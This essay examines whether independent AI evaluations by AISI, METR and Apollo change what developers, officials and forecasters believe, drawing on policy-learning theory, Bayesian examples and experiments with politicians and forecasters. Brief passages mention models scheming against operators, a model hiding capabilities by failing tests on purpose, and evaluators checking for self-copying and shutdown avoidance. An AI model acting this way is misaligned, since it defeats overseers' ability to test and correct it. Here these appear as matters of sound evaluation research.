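# Do independent evaluations of AI systems change what developers and policymakers think and do?

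## How new evidence meets settled positions

An independent evaluation of an AI system is a test or review by a body that neither built the system nor profits from its sale. Most of these evaluations measure what a system can do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer or coach an untrained person through a laboratory procedure. Government evaluators include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nonprofit evaluators include METR, which measures how much work AI systems can do unaided, and Apollo Research, which looks for systems that deceive their users. *The Standards Metaphor*, a law review article by Abdu and Jacobs, traces the field to universities, government and industry, with nongovernmental organisations and new political movements increasingly joining them.

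Developers, the companies that build and release AI systems, also test their own models. An outside tester has no product to sell, but how independent it is depends on how much access the developer grants, who pays for the work, and whether the tester may publish unwelcome findings.

Evaluators publish results hoping that someone will act on them. Their readers include officials, legislators, forecasters, campaigners and developers, most of whom already have a view when they encounter a new result. Political scientists have studied how people who have already taken sides respond to technical evidence for about forty years, mostly in disputes over water, energy and transport. Their research is a reasonable guide to how much an AI evaluation is likely to influence its readers.

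### The case for outside testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its reasons for independent testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post published before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. A company has a stake in what it reports about its own model, so a tester without that stake can check the company's claims and give the public grounds to believe them. Developers also benefit, because a tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards can report it for the developer to fix. Governments learn what is coming and can revise their response as repeated tests show capabilities rising. A state body can also bring in national security expertise.

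The methods differ in cost and in how much they can prove. AISI's cheapest tests are automated question sets, which another AI model marks against an expert-written rubric. Agent tests give the model software tools and a longer task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a hidden item on a target computer. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. AISI arranges these methods in tiers. An automated round takes one to two weeks, including the report, and a worrying result leads to slower, more thorough testing. AISI also warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and it considers the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. These limits make it harder to persuade doubters, who have the most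 reason to discount the quick tests that evaluators can run on every new model.

Other evaluators have been more open about wanting to change minds. Apollo Research has written that demonstrations of misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, might convince influential people that the problem is serious and lead them to propose regulation. METR says its purpose is to enable good decisions about AI development.

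### The case against

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, sharply criticizes this plan in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. The critic quotes Apollo's own account of how its work should do good, whose first two assumptions are that regulations require external audits and that they require action when an audit finds something alarming. The critic replies that no such regulation exists, so a developer can release a model even after an evaluator finds a dangerous capability. The critic also argues that the practice reverses the burden of proof. Because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, the critic thinks companies should have to prove their work safe, but now development continues until an outsider proves a particular system dangerous.

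The essay also disputes that the evaluations are "independent". Developers decide who gets access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and unnamed insiders told the critic that they would lose access if they spoke against a company. The essay has better evidence in a quoted interview with METR's chief executive, who said that METR's work up to then did not amount to meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authority to alert anyone.

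Leicht, a milder critic who wants evaluations to succeed, wrote *The AI Eval Political Economy* when OpenAI's o1 model was recent and no jurisdiction required a model to pass a test before release. Developers were publishing worrying results alongside their new models and releasing the models anyway. Leicht argues that each time this happens, officials and the public come to think that a bad result calls for no response. Opponents of regulation can also point out that evaluators sounded worried about the last model and nothing happened. Leicht proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, attach a recommendation to each result, ranging from "do not release" to "release without limits", and state whether the finding concerns this model or the direction of the technology.

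Leicht describes another difficulty as the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that looks like either animal. Suppose a tester reports that a model schemed against its operators under certain conditions. People who already feared scheming take this as proof that the model can scheme, while those who did not fear it look at the conditions and conclude that the tester induced the behaviour. Neither side changes its mind, and the two cannot agree on a threshold for a law.

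The campaigner Holly Elmore goes further, saying in an exchange in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?* that no scientific result will replace advocacy, because people know too little about advanced AI for a finding to matter unless it comes with policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replies that evaluations also keep experts informed, which is a benefit, though a much smaller one than Apollo had in mind.

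Readers of the ControlAI adviser's essay raised two objections to its main claim. One reader listed existing laws, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said that evaluators' work had helped to get such laws passed. Another said that legislators find it easier to impose a duty when the people and methods to enforce it already exist. Both objections weaken the claim that evaluators work in a legal vacuum. They do less to weaken the narrower complaint, which Leicht shares, because a law that makes companies publish or report falls short of a rule that halts a release after a bad test result.

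Opponents of regulation can also delay it by calling for policy to be based on evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that defenders of tobacco did this around 1965 and defenders of fossil fuels around 1985. If opponents of a rule can always ask for another study, each new evaluation may only lead to a request for the next. The paper still supports using evidence, and argues that the first AI regulations should help produce it. It lists 15 goals for such rules.

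### The advocacy coalition framework

Supporters and critics of evaluations disagree, in effect, about how people with fixed positions respond to information. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed a theory of such responses in the 1980s, partly because they thought scholars of politics had neglected the role of scientific and technical information. Weible and Nohrstedt explain the theory in full in *The advocacy coalition framework*.

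The theory begins with a policy subsystem, which is everyone who tries to influence policy on one subject in one territory, including officials, companies, nonprofits, scientists, consultants and journalists. They have limited time and attention, so they use their existing beliefs to sort what they hear. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith divided those beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how to weigh liberty against security. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, for example that government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as which test score should trigger a review. The theory predicts that people under pressure will give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in their policy core beliefs.

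An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their behaviour. A policy subsystem usually contains between one and five coalitions, and on major disputes their allies and opponents should stay fairly stable for a decade or so. On this view, government policy reflects the beliefs of whichever coalition is winning. During conflict, people come to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, because they remember losses better than gains. Sabatier and his colleagues named this distortion the devil shift. People affected by it can easily attribute an inconvenient finding to bad intent if the tester has ties to the other side.

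Coalitions use technical information to argue with opponents and rally supporters, and neither use requires anyone to change their mind. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith reserved the term "policy-oriented learning" for a lasting change in thought or intention that comes from experience and concerns a person's policy beliefs. They expected such learning to spread from one coalition to another only under favourable conditions.

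Coalitions are more likely to learn from each other when the level of conflict is intermediate. When little is at stake, they attend to other things, and when a great deal is at stake, they defend their positions and attack whatever the other side produces. Both coalitions also need the technical resources to take part in the debate, and the dispute should touch secondary beliefs on at least one side, so that someone can concede a point without giving up their core position. A forum helps if it is prestigious enough to make professionals from both coalitions attend and if professional norms govern the discussion. Learning is also more likely where there are accepted quantitative data and theory, and where the problem concerns a natural system, such as a river or a gas, because natural systems don't change their behaviour to influence the debate and scientists can run controlled experiments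 on them.

AI evaluations meet these conditions unevenly. They produce numbers, but the theory connecting scores to harm is weak. AISI says it cannot turn test results into risk assessments without rigorous models of how capabilities lead to harm. Outside bodies now have technical staff, but developers control the models. An AI system may also not be a stable object of study, since AISI says someone could manipulate it to fail a particular test and so hide what it can do.

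The theory also describes policy brokers, participants who care mainly about limiting conflict and reaching a workable compromise. It predicts that information may change policy by changing the brokers' views, even if it doesn't persuade the opposing coalition. If this is right, a study that found no change in the views of committed opponents of AI regulation would not show that evaluations had failed.

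### What studies of the framework have found

Tests of these predictions have had mixed results. A 2009 review of applications of the framework, which Weible and Nohrstedt draw on, found that researchers had tested the predictions about conflict and forums most often and those about natural systems and brokers least. So the route through brokers, which offers evaluators the most hope, has had little testing. The review also found that learning within a coalition tends to reinforce what its members already think, while the evidence for learning between coalitions is mixed. A study of Danish pharmacy policy found opponents learning from each other on secondary matters, as the theory predicts, but it also found them learning on policy core beliefs, which the theory does not predict.

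Coalitions are less fixed than the theory suggests. Weible and Nohrstedt cite studies that found a mixture of stability and defection, including one by Sabatier and Anne Brasher on environmental policy at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, between 1964 and 1985. Its title describes a movement "from vague consensus to clearly differentiated coalitions". After two decades of dispute, the sides were further apart and better defined, which shows that time and accumulating information do not always bring people together.

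Later work is also mixed. Plümer's *When does policy learning lead to policy change?* reports that a study of oil and gas development in Colorado found mostly reinforcement of existing beliefs and few cases of change, whereas research on shale gas in two Canadian provinces found policy actors who overcame their biases over time. *Assessing the Past and Planning the Future*, by Ingold, Nohrstedt and Weible, still describes important gaps in what the field knows about learning and how it relates to policy change.

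The most detailed measurement of individuals comes from Belgium. In *Policy learning over a decade or more and the role of interests*, Moyson (2016) examined whether people in a policy field revise their preferences to suit their interests or stay open to other arguments. In 2012, Moyson surveyed officials, regulators, managers and interest group representatives in Belgium's rail and electricity sectors, which the country had been opening to competition under a European Union programme since the late 1990s. The survey produced usable answers from 376 people in 38 organisations. They rated four principles of the reform, such as oversight by independent regulators, on a five-point scale from very unfavourable to very favourable. Each person gave one set of ratings for when they first became involved and another for the present, and Moyson measured learning as the difference between the two.

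Opinions had moved little. On a combined scale from about −7 to +7, the average change was 0.35 in rail and 1.63 in electricity, both towards the reform, though individuals varied a good deal. People whose organisations had gained from the reform tended to have moved further in its favour than people whose organisations had lost. Personal gains and losses in pay, promotion or working conditions showed the same pattern, but their effect was no longer statistically significant once Moyson accounted for the organisation's gains and losses. How much a person generally cared about money or success made no difference to the pattern.

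The effect was modest. Age, sex, sector and other background factors explained 6% of the variation in how far people's opinions moved, and adding interests raised this to 11% or 12%. Moyson infers that policy actors are open to many arguments besides their own advantage. That may be true, but unexplained variation is weak evidence for it, because it also includes random error and faulty memory. The main weakness of the design is that it relies on people's memory of their opinions in the 1990s, which nobody recorded at the time. Moyson removed 32 respondents who lacked conviction about their past or present views, but accepts in the article that a survey following the same people over time would have been more reliable.

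A second article by Moyson from the same 2012 survey, *Cognition and policy change* (2017), is more directly relevant to evaluations. According to the abstract published by ISPOLE, his institute at Louvain, data on 293 of these actors showed that people who had changed their beliefs about what the reform would achieve did not necessarily change their support for it. Moyson attributes this to biased assimilation, a form of motivated reasoning in which people interpret new information to fit what they already favour. This tendency was stronger among people who were more curious about politics, and commitment to the policy process appeared to make no difference.

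### Why honest readers can still disagree

It would be a mistake to put every unmoved reader down to bias. Bayes' rule, the standard account in probability theory of how to revise a belief, allows two people to see the same result, reason correctly, and remain far apart. In its simplest form the rule works with odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the system is dangerous ÷ chance of the result if it is safe)

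Suppose a test labels 50% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones "dangerous". A positive result is five times as likely from a dangerous system, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 5. A reader who initially put the probability of danger at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) moves to 83% (5 to 1). A reader who began at 1% (1 to 99) moves to about 5% (5 to 99). The gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to about 78, even though both have responded fully to the evidence. The second reader would need three such independent positive results in total to pass 50%.

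A positive result also moves readers less when they distrust the tester. Suppose the reader at 50% thinks there is only a 20% chance that the test is sound, and that an unsound test would come back positive 30% of the time whether or not the system was dangerous. The chance of a positive result is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 for a dangerous system and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26 for a safe one. A positive result now raises the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of only about 1.3, and the reader moves from 50% to about 57%.

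The same result should also change what people think of the tester, in different directions depending on what they already believed. A sceptic who is nearly sure the system is safe would expect a sound test to come back negative, so a positive result counts against the test. The table gives the figures for three starting points.

| Belief that the system is dangerous, before | After a positive result, with full trust in the test | After a positive result, with 20% trust | That 20% trust, after the result |
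|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1.3% | 8% |
| 50% | 83% | 57% | 20% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 28% |

A committed sceptic who trusts an evaluator less after a worrying result may be reasoning properly from a doubtful starting point. The devil shift, the tendency to see opponents as more malicious and powerful than they are, would make that starting point worse. Plümer cites compatible policy research in which learning depends on how strongly people held their earlier beliefs and how much weight they give the new information. A second score from the same distrusted source adds little weight, much less than a result from a tester both sides respect or a method sceptics have checked themselves.

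Negative results are even weaker evidence in this example. Because the test misses half of all dangerous systems, a clean result lowers a fully trusting reader's estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous only from 50% to about 36%. Declaring the system safe because it passed would overstate the evidence.

Honest disagreement and motivated reasoning look alike from outside once an evaluation's result is known, but they are easier to tell apart beforehand. A reader who is updating honestly can say in advance which result would change their view and roughly how much, then keep to that, whereas a motivated reader tends to find the flaw in the test after seeing the result.

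### Conduct, stated policy and belief

An evaluation can change an actor's conduct, stated policy, or beliefs. Any one of these can easily change without the others, so whether the evaluation "changed anything" is too loose a question to answer. Conduct covers actions, such as a company delaying a release or repairing a fault, an agency hiring testers, or a legislature passing a law. Stated policy covers announced positions, such as a minister's speech or a developer's published safety commitments. Beliefs are what the people concerned hold to be true, such as how likely a model is to be able to help someone make a weapon.

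A company may fix a fault because of bad publicity while its engineers still think the tester was wrong. An official may become privately alarmed but do nothing because they lack the authority or the votes. Plümer describes several ways a change can stall. A person may revise a belief about a policy but keep the same preference, as many of the Belgians Moyson studied did. For example, someone might accept new evidence that a policy harms the environment but still support it because the economy matters more to them. Beliefs and preferences may both change while government policy stays the same, because the people who learned do not make the decisions or because nobody tells the decision-makers what was learned. Policy may also change in a way that does not match what people learned. Plümer calls a policy change congruent only when belief, preference and policy all change and agree.

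Policy can also change without anyone having learned anything. Plümer describes an Italian study of how towns ran a food stamp programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, which found cases of learning with change, learning alone, change alone, and neither. Researchers have often taken a new policy as proof that somebody learned. By that reasoning, an evaluation would get credit for every decision that happened to follow it.

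Showing that an evaluation caused a change takes several checks, and the easiest is timing. The developer or government must have made the change after seeing the result, which may have been weeks before the public saw it, since both often receive findings early. If a plan was already in draft before the test, the evaluation can have influenced at most its final details.

A decision that cites a particular finding and addresses the weakness the tester found is better evidence of an evaluation's influence than one that refers only to safety in general. Publicly stated reasons are still open to doubt, because people cite evidence for positions they would have taken anyway. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US regulators, uses a borrowed distinction between issue advocates, whose evidence narrows the choice towards a policy they already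 support, and honest brokers, whose evidence widens the range of options. An evaluation that appears only in issue advocates' submissions has reached the regulator, but this does not show that it persuaded anyone. Internal documents, votes against party or commercial interest, and opinions recorded before the result are harder to stage.

When policy changes after an evaluation, something else may have caused the change. In the advocacy coalition framework, learning is only one path to major policy change. The paths also include shocks from outside the policy subsystem, events within it, and negotiated agreements, and none of these is enough by itself. Agreements are more likely when both sides find the current situation intolerable and have nowhere else to take their case. For AI, other causes could include an accident, an election, a lawsuit, a competitor's product launch or the prospect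 of a new law, and an evaluation often appears in the same month as one of them. The evaluation may still have mattered, for example by determining which remedy people chose after an accident had convinced them they needed one.

The strongest check on whether an evaluation caused a change is a comparison with similar actors who did not see the result, or about whom the tester published nothing. If companies whose products a tester examined fixed their faults and comparable untested companies did not, an industry-wide trend is unlikely to explain the fixes. Such comparisons are rare at the top of the AI industry, because the few developers and governments involved read the same reports within days of each other. Experiments in which researchers randomly choose which politicians or forecasters see the evidence provide a comparison group, but they mostly measure beliefs and seldom measure behavior.

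## Experiments on how officials and forecasters revise their beliefs

Danish city councils can run services such as schools and road maintenance themselves or pay private companies to do it, and politicians divide over the choice along ideological lines. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) used this dispute to test whether elected politicians can read a simple table correctly when they dislike the answer. They emailed all 2,445 Danish city councillors in November 2014, and 954 replied.

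The councillors first answered three questions about public and private provision. Later in the survey, they saw invented satisfaction figures for two schools or two road maintenance suppliers and had to say which performed better. In the school version, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 dissatisfied at one school, compared with 47 and 9 at the other. The second school is better because about 84% of its parents are satisfied, compared with about 77% at the first, but a hasty reader may choose the first because it has more satisfied parents.

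Some councillors, chosen at random, saw only the names "A" and "B", and 73–77% of them answered correctly, whatever their opinions on privatisation. The rest saw the same numbers labelled "public" and "private". Among these councillors, 84–98% of those whose opinions fitted the correct answer got it right, compared with 38–61% of those whose opinions were most at odds with it. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. When the researchers put the same questions to 1,006 Danish citizens two years later, the citizens showed a similar bias about schools but not about roads. Overall, citizens and councillors did not differ significantly, so experience in office had not made the councillors less biased.

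Because only the labels changed, the experiment is good evidence that the labels caused the errors. It is weaker evidence of how politicians form their opinions, since nobody asked the councillors whether the figures had changed their view of privatisation. A councillor who believed that private schools were generally worse might also have used that belief in answering, which would be a form of Bayesian reasoning. Baekgaard and colleagues cannot exclude this, but they think it less likely than motivated reasoning because the question asked for a judgment from the table alone. The figures were openly fictitious and a wrong answer had no consequences, so some councillors may just have been expressing a political preference.

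A third experiment tested whether more evidence would make councillors more willing to accept results they disliked, as the researchers expected. The councillors compared two providers of rehabilitation after surgery, using one, three or five rows of results. In every row the same provider did better, with a success rate of about 83% against 75%. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. It grew because supporters answered correctly more often when they had more rows, while opponents hardly changed.

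The widening was statistically significant only when the private provider did better and only between one row and five, so it is uncertain whether more evidence increases disagreement among politicians. The experiment more firmly supports the modest conclusion that extra evidence did not reduce it.

Making politicians explain their reasoning may not help much either. Christensen and Moynihan asked Danish local politicians and members of the public to justify how they had interpreted information about services. This reduced bias among the public, especially those most interested in politics, but politicians were more resistant. Strong political interest therefore seems unlikely to explain the politicians' resistance. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn on the job to hold their position when evidence contradicts it, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

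### Optimism and neglected uncertainty

Politicians often depend on officials and advisers to read research for them. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They met most of the participants at workshops or at the banks' headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level staff in government. The others were researchers or practitioners, such as the operational staff of aid agencies.

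Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of hypothetical programmes to raise school enrolment from 90%. They then saw two invented results and assigned the probabilities again. One result was randomly set two percentage points above or below the participant's own average estimate. The researchers also varied whether the results came with confidence intervals (ranges that express statistical uncertainty) and whether those intervals were narrow or wide.

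Vivalt and Coville measured how far each person moved with a weight, *k*:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate)

Someone with a *k* of 0 ignores the result, and someone with a *k* of 1 adopts it completely. Under Bayes' rule, *k* depends on how uncertain the person was and how uncertain the result is, both measured as variances:

*k* = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of result)

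Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 points, with a variance of 1, and then sees a result of 5. If the result also has a variance of 1, the official should move halfway, to 4. If the result is less precise, with a variance of 3, the official should move only a quarter of the way, to 3.5. If the result is 1 instead of 5, the official should lower the estimate by the same amounts.

The participants departed from this rule in two ways. They revised their beliefs more after better-than-expected results than after worse-than-expected ones, and they paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would, and to be too sure of it, with a 95% range 31% narrower than it should be.

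Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups updated their beliefs, though with fewer than 90 policymakers in the sample they could have missed a modest one. Many participants were attending workshops on impact evaluation, so they were probably more receptive to evidence than most officials.

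The way results were presented made some difference. People responded more appropriately to the precision of a result when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Evaluators of AI systems could easily apply this by stating next to each score how many tasks or people it was based on.

### The Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) followed officials in Brazil after they returned to their offices, which neither of these experiments did. Brazilian mayors have considerable power over local policy. The researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains and represents local governments.

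In the first of two experiments, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up tickets in a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, to see the result of a real study. On average they offered tickets worth about US$36, under the researchers' assumptions about the value of the trip. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates roughly 30% of the way towards it, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

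Officials gave larger studies more weight, but not enough. A study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Under simplified Bayesian assumptions, officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their prior beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. This resembles the neglect of uncertainty that Vivalt and Coville found. But Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured good news or results that confirmed their expectations.

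The second experiment tested whether research could change policy among 1,818 mayors at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, and about 38% of those invited attended. An instructor described several randomised trials in which letters had increased tax payments, showed a template, and explained which wording worked. In Peru, for example, a simple letter had raised compliance by 10%, and one adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. Each mayor who attended took away a printed summary.

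Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders, and attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. It applies to mayors who would accept such an invitation, but averaged over everyone invited, including those who stayed away, the effect is about 4 points.

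The mayors' estimates of how well the letters worked were also closer to the 12% figure presented at the session. So were their tax officials' estimates, which suggests that the mayors had passed the information on. The session did not increase the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, so it probably did more than remind mayors to collect taxes. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation to send letters, with no research behind it, would have worked equally well.

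### Why the mayors moved and the councillors did not

The mayors had little to give up by accepting the research, because they already wanted more tax revenue and the letters were a cheap way to raise it that no political camp had a strong reason to oppose. In the terms of the advocacy coalition framework, the session involved only a secondary belief about means. The Danish figures were relevant to whether governments or companies should provide public services, which is close to a policy core belief for many councillors.

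The mayors also had the authority to act on what they learned, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a policy that was easy to adopt. Evidence about an expensive or divisive reform might have left the mayors better informed without changing what they did. The Danish survey did not offer the councillors a policy to adopt.

Hjort and colleagues found no confirmation bias, but this does not contradict the Danish result. They compared each study with what an official had expected the programme to achieve, and an official can be wrong about the size of an effect without having any political stake in it. The Brazilian and Danish experiments also differed in country, subject and outcome, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. The best evidence that political attachment matters comes from the Danish experiment, where councillors read the same numbers well only when the words "public" and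 "private" did not appear. This evidence needs some qualification because the bias also appeared for road maintenance, which Baekgaard and colleagues considered a less politicised service.

The mayors may also have been influenced by who presented the research, since they heard it from a local instructor at a meeting run by an organisation they knew. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between programmes that differed in their estimated effects and in who supported them. Policymakers would accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if it was supported by an impact evaluation from their own country. Both figures are larger than the effect of most such programmes.

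If the same holds for AI, a government may listen more closely to its own testing institute than to an equally competent foreign one. The experiments also suggest that evaluators will more easily get a developer to fix a specific fault than persuade an opponent of regulation that governments should control releases.

### Forecasters who disagree about AI catastrophe

Skilled forecasters should be more receptive than politicians, since their reputations depend on accuracy and they have no voters to please. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to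 find out why they disagree.

Half the participants were specialists worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, and two specialists. An earlier tournament had also ended in disagreement, which some readers blamed on a lack of serious engagement. This time the participants had eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

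The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

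The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. Most would have an answer by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each participant's answers implied if the event did not happen. A good crux has to be reasonably uncertain as well as important, because a shocking event that nobody expects adds little to the average change in a participant's estimate.

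One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table gives each group's median answers to this and three other questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk of catastrophe if it happens / if not |
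|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomy | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Governments require tests before release | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Leading alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. For the median pair, they calculated that learning whether evaluators had found dangerous autonomy would reduce the gap between the two from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This is an average over both possible answers, and it takes into account that the sceptic considers such a finding very unlikely and that the concerned participant would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one.

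The figure therefore understates how much an actual finding would affect the sceptics. Their median estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they must have given such a finding at most a 10% chance, since a higher chance would put their present estimate above 0.1%. The two groups would remain almost as far apart in percentage points, but the concerned group's estimate would be 25 times the sceptics' instead of more than 200 times. Several sceptics said that they already regarded a 1% risk as high, so a finding could affect how seriously they take the problem.

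The sceptics said they distrusted long theoretical arguments and would respond more to demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. This supports the case for evaluations, but the sceptics were only predicting their own reactions. When they saw an actual finding, they might question the test conditions, as Leicht's rabbit-duck problem predicts. The two groups also tended to be uncertain about different things. The concerned participants cared most about progress in preventing misalignment, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI systems to gain power.

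Each group also expected to learn from its own experts. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters changed their minds. For the concerned group, the views of leading alignment researchers ranked near the top. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust as a sign of surprising new information. An evaluator may therefore reach sceptics sooner by convincing a few forecasters whom the sceptics respect. A law requiring tests before release would not have changed the median estimate in either group, though the two groups disagreed sharply about whether governments would pass one.

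Much of the disagreement concerned timing and general outlook. Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100 (88% and 90%). For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, whereas the concerned participants had in mind the many species that died out after humans arrived. A test of one AI system has little bearing on either view. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its percentages are a poor guide to expert opinion in general.

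### METR's time horizon

Forecasters have more chances to revise their views when evaluators repeat a measurement for each new model. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the model the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

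A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would then have a four-hour horizon at 80%, because dividing the task length by four raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised would want a success rate well above 80%.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited the measure when it changed its forecast dates for advanced AI in April 2026. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The group already took rapid progress seriously, so the measurement refined an existing view, which is easier than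 persuading a sceptic.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a broader panel. The institute defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has also compared shorter-term forecasts with results, and says that recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those errors are a good reason to revise forecasts of test scores but a weaker reason to abandon the 2050 date, because a system could do very well on tests and still fall short in many occupations.

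Critics use this gap between test results and wider ability in their arguments. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam points to OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which Naam reads as flat. This is a sound objection to the claim that AI is already speeding up its own development, because research tasks bear more directly on that claim than timed software tasks do. A clear rise in the research results would count against Naam's argument.

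In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the newspaper *Expansión* reported. Under the panel's definition, no single test score could settle that question, so rejecting the label does not by itself change the standard. Marcus would have changed it if he had earlier accepted a particular result as sufficient and then stopped accepting it. Similarly, forecasters who extend METR's trend should be able to say how much the doubling would have to slow before they changed their forecasts to later dates.

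METR has given reasons for caution about the highest values. In March 2026 it corrected its modelling assumptions, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A test with too few long tasks can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much. The Mythos figure is therefore good evidence against the expectation that models would stall at tasks of an hour or two, but forecasters cannot use it to judge whether progress sped up or slowed down after that point.

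## The ozone assessments, governments and DuPont, 1974 to 1995

In 1975, the American chemical company DuPont made an unusual promise to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) if credible research showed that they were a significant threat to health or the environment. DuPont was the world's largest producer of these chemicals, which were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. It resisted controls for most of the next thirteen years. Then, in March 1988, it announced that it would phase CFCs out, nine days after an international panel reported that the ozone layer had begun to thin. Historians still disagree about how much the evidence influenced DuPont's decision.

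CFCs are so stable that they survive the lower atmosphere and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. In the simplest form of the reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

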